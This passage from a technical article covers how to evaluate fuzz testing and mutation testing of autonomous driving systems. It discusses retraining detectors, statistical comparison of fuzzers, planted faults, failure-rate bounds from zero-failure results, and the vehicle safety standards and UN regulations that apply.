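Some of the retrained detectors used only failures that also increased neuron coverage. They did no better than the rest, with an average gain on corrupted images of 36.7%, compared with 39.3% without the coverage rule. This agrees with the doubts about coverage that arose with image classifiers, but only two detectors in this group were trained without the rule, too few to read much into the small difference.

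The gains are harder to interpret. Pavlitskaya and colleagues added both the altered pictures and their originals to the training set, and the first detector had never trained on those originals. A 26% improvement on clean images suggests that much of the gain came from having more pictures rather than from the alterations. The study had no control detector retrained with the same number of new but unaltered pictures, which would have separated the two effects. The paper also reports a 26% gain on "naturally mutated" images, but this matches its average gain on clean images and probably comes from the same test.

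The adversarial result has another problem, because the researchers made the attack images in advance. An attacker would compute new ones against the retrained detector, and those would probably do more damage.

Newer results raise similar doubts. RoboDistill's high scores in rain and snow, for example, came after training on the benchmark's own types of corruption.

A retest therefore needs fresh mutations, made after retraining and from drives that the developers kept out of it. Suppose a team retrains the truck detector on images with cracked lenses and measures how often it finds the truck:

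| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The saved failures | 0% | 95% |
| New cracks on the same drives | 60% | 90% |
| New cracks on new drives | 60% | 72% |
| Raindrops, which the team didn't train on | 70% | 68% |
| Clean images from new drives | 99% | 97% |

The first row mostly measures memorization. The third gives the best estimate of how much the repair helped, a gain of 12 points. The last row may be a reason to reject the retrained model, which misses three times as many trucks in clear weather as the old one. The fuzzer should also search the retrained model from scratch, since it may now fail on different inputs.

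### Comparing one fuzzer with another

Showing that a new fuzzer is better requires the random-search baseline and equal budgets described earlier, as well as enough repeated runs. If each method runs three times, every run of the new one might find more causes than every run of the old one. But if the methods were equally good, complete separation in one direction or the other would still happen 10% of the time. With five runs each, the figure is 0.8%. DriveFuzz compared three runs with feedback to three without, so even complete separation would have been weak evidence.

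Evaluations should count distinct causes, since 40 failures from 9 causes help developers more than 5,000 failures from 3. They also have to include setup in the time budget, because if a researcher needs two weeks to adapt a method to each system, random search could have run for those two weeks.

Cao and colleagues' study is a good model in this respect. Both methods started from the same failures, used the same language models and simulator, and produced the same number of variants. The researchers compared the results pair by pair in their statistical test, and reported both the significant result and the non-significant one.

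### Planting faults to test the tests

A fuzzing campaign may find no failures because the system is good or because the testing was poor. Adding faults to the system on purpose and checking whether the tests detect them helps show which is the case. This is called mutation testing, and it differs from fuzzing in that it changes the program instead of the input.

For example, a developer can delete the length check from the packet decoder or swap two coordinates. If the campaign doesn't detect the deleted check, its good result for the decoder is very weak evidence that it works correctly.

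*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes planting temporary faults in the messages that pass between perception, planning and control. A hazard analysis determines which faults to plant. It starts with what the car must never do and works back to the messages that could make the car do it.

A planted fault might delete the truck from the object list between 2 and 3 seconds into the drive. Suppose the planner brakes at 6 m/s² once the list shows the truck within 22 m, and the tests use three starting distances:

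| Truck's distance at the start | Distance while hidden | Result | Shin's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 50 to 35 m | The car drives exactly as before | Not killed |
| 65 m | 35 to 20 m | The car brakes slightly later and stops | Weakly killed |
| 50 m | 20 to about 5 m | The car hits the truck | Strongly killed |

A test "kills" a planted fault by exposing it. The kill is weak if the fault changes the steering, throttle or brakes but not the safety outcome, and strong if the fault breaks a safety rule that the original system kept. Tests at only the first two distances would never reveal that losing track of the truck for a second can be fatal, so the tester needs to add more.

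Shin treats a fault as harmless by design if it never changes the controls in any test, and requires a strong kill for every other fault. This seems too demanding, because a strong kill may be impossible for some of them. Deleting the truck for a single frame, for example, may slightly delay braking in many drives but never cause a crash, because the car handles it safely.

The paper describes a plan and reports no experiments. Nobody has yet shown that tests which expose simple planted faults in driving systems also expose complicated real ones, although this has been found in ordinary software. Random differences between simulator runs can be mistaken for weak kills.

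### What zero failures means

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With n = 100,000, the limit is about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. If one input had failed, the limit would be about 4.7 in 100,000.

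The calculation requires that the inputs are a random sample of real operation, that they are independent of each other, and that the oracle would have detected a failure. Consecutive camera frames aren't independent, because a model that detects a truck in one frame will probably detect it in the next. At 10 frames a second, 100,000 frames cover 2.8 hours. If each 10-second stretch counts as one sample, those frames provide only 1,000 samples, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000.

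Even a valid limit on the failure rate can be unimpressive. If the samples are 100,000 separate 10-second drives, a limit of 3 failures per 100,000 drives still allows one failure about every 93 hours of driving.

Fuzzed inputs aren't a random sample of real operation, so the limit doesn't apply to them and can be too high or too low. A fuzzer that spends half its time on thick fog will find far more failures than a car that meets such fog once a year. But suppose the car fails on every overturned truck, and one real drive in 10,000 includes one. If no seed shows an overturned truck, 100,000 fuzzed tests can all pass, although the true failure rate is more than three times the limit calculated from those tests.

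A tester can sometimes correct for the difference by weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in real driving. If fog makes up 1% of real driving and half the tests, a 1% failure rate in the fog tests contributes 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall rate. This works if the tester draws fog densities at random from realistic ones, but not if a search chooses the tests, because their probability in real traffic is unknown.

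### Estimating what remains

Rarely seen failures give some information about failures nobody has seen. Suppose 20,000 random tests reveal 12 causes, of which 4 appeared exactly once and 2 exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new cause is

(causes seen once) / (tests) = 4 / 20,000, or 1 in 5,000

A related formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed, gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen causes:

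(causes seen once)² / (2 × causes seen twice) = 16 / 4 = 4

So there are probably at least 16 causes in total. Both estimates assume that the tests are independent and come from one unchanging source. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption whenever it adds an input to its corpus. Bad grouping also distorts the result, since splitting one cause into several groups adds causes that seem to have appeared once.

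Planting faults in the system gives another estimate of how many real ones remain. If a campaign finds 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%, and 21 real ones, the system may contain 21/0.7, or 30, real faults, with 9 still hidden. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be between about 46% and 88%, which puts the total between 24 and 46. The estimate is also valid only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and those that survive earlier testing are probably harder to find.

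None of these methods can estimate failures that the mutations can't reach or the oracle can't detect. They are best used to decide whether more of the same testing is worthwhile.

### What the standards require

No major vehicle standard sets a number of fuzz tests to pass. These five are the most relevant:

| Document | What it requires | Fuzz testing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity | Analysis of threats over the vehicle's whole life, and evidence that the protections work | An example of a way to look for unknown weaknesses, but not compulsory |
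| UN Regulation 155, on approval of vehicle cybersecurity | An audited management system and sufficient testing of the protections | Not named |
| ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without a breakdown, such as a detector's limits in low sun | Evaluation of known dangerous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Not compulsory, though the methods it lists include tests with randomised inputs |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, control of its data, testing, and monitoring in use | Not compulsory |
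| UL 4600, on autonomous products | A safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe | Not compulsory |

Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, while the others are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Fuzzing the packet decoder fits best under the cybersecurity documents, and fuzzing with fog or glare fits best under ISO 21448. In a UL 4600 safety case, a fuzzing campaign could support a narrow claim, for example that the decoder survives truncated packets, but the developer would also have to explain the limits of the evidence.

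On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted two regulations covering automated driving as a whole: Global Technical Regulation 26 and a matching UN regulation, now numbered 185. They require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor vehicles after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

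The two texts take effect in different ways. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It can't be in force before late January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft, which its depositary received on 28 July. UN News had said in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation takes effect through national law. Canada, for example, will probably update its own standards in the coming years, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones.

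According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Fuzzing could serve as evidence under this approach, but the manufacturer and the assessor would have to decide how much is enough. Song and colleagues describe the lack of established acceptance criteria as one of the basic difficulties of testing these systems.

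Regulators are still working out the details. Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that in September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching provision for assessing them. It also raised questions about the "mitigated risk condition" (the UN's term for what this field usually calls a minimal risk condition), including what a car may do after reaching one. In October, Japan proposed a review of whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because their failures are hard to reproduce and trace to a cause. A new workshop on applying the rules first met on 15 October. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027.
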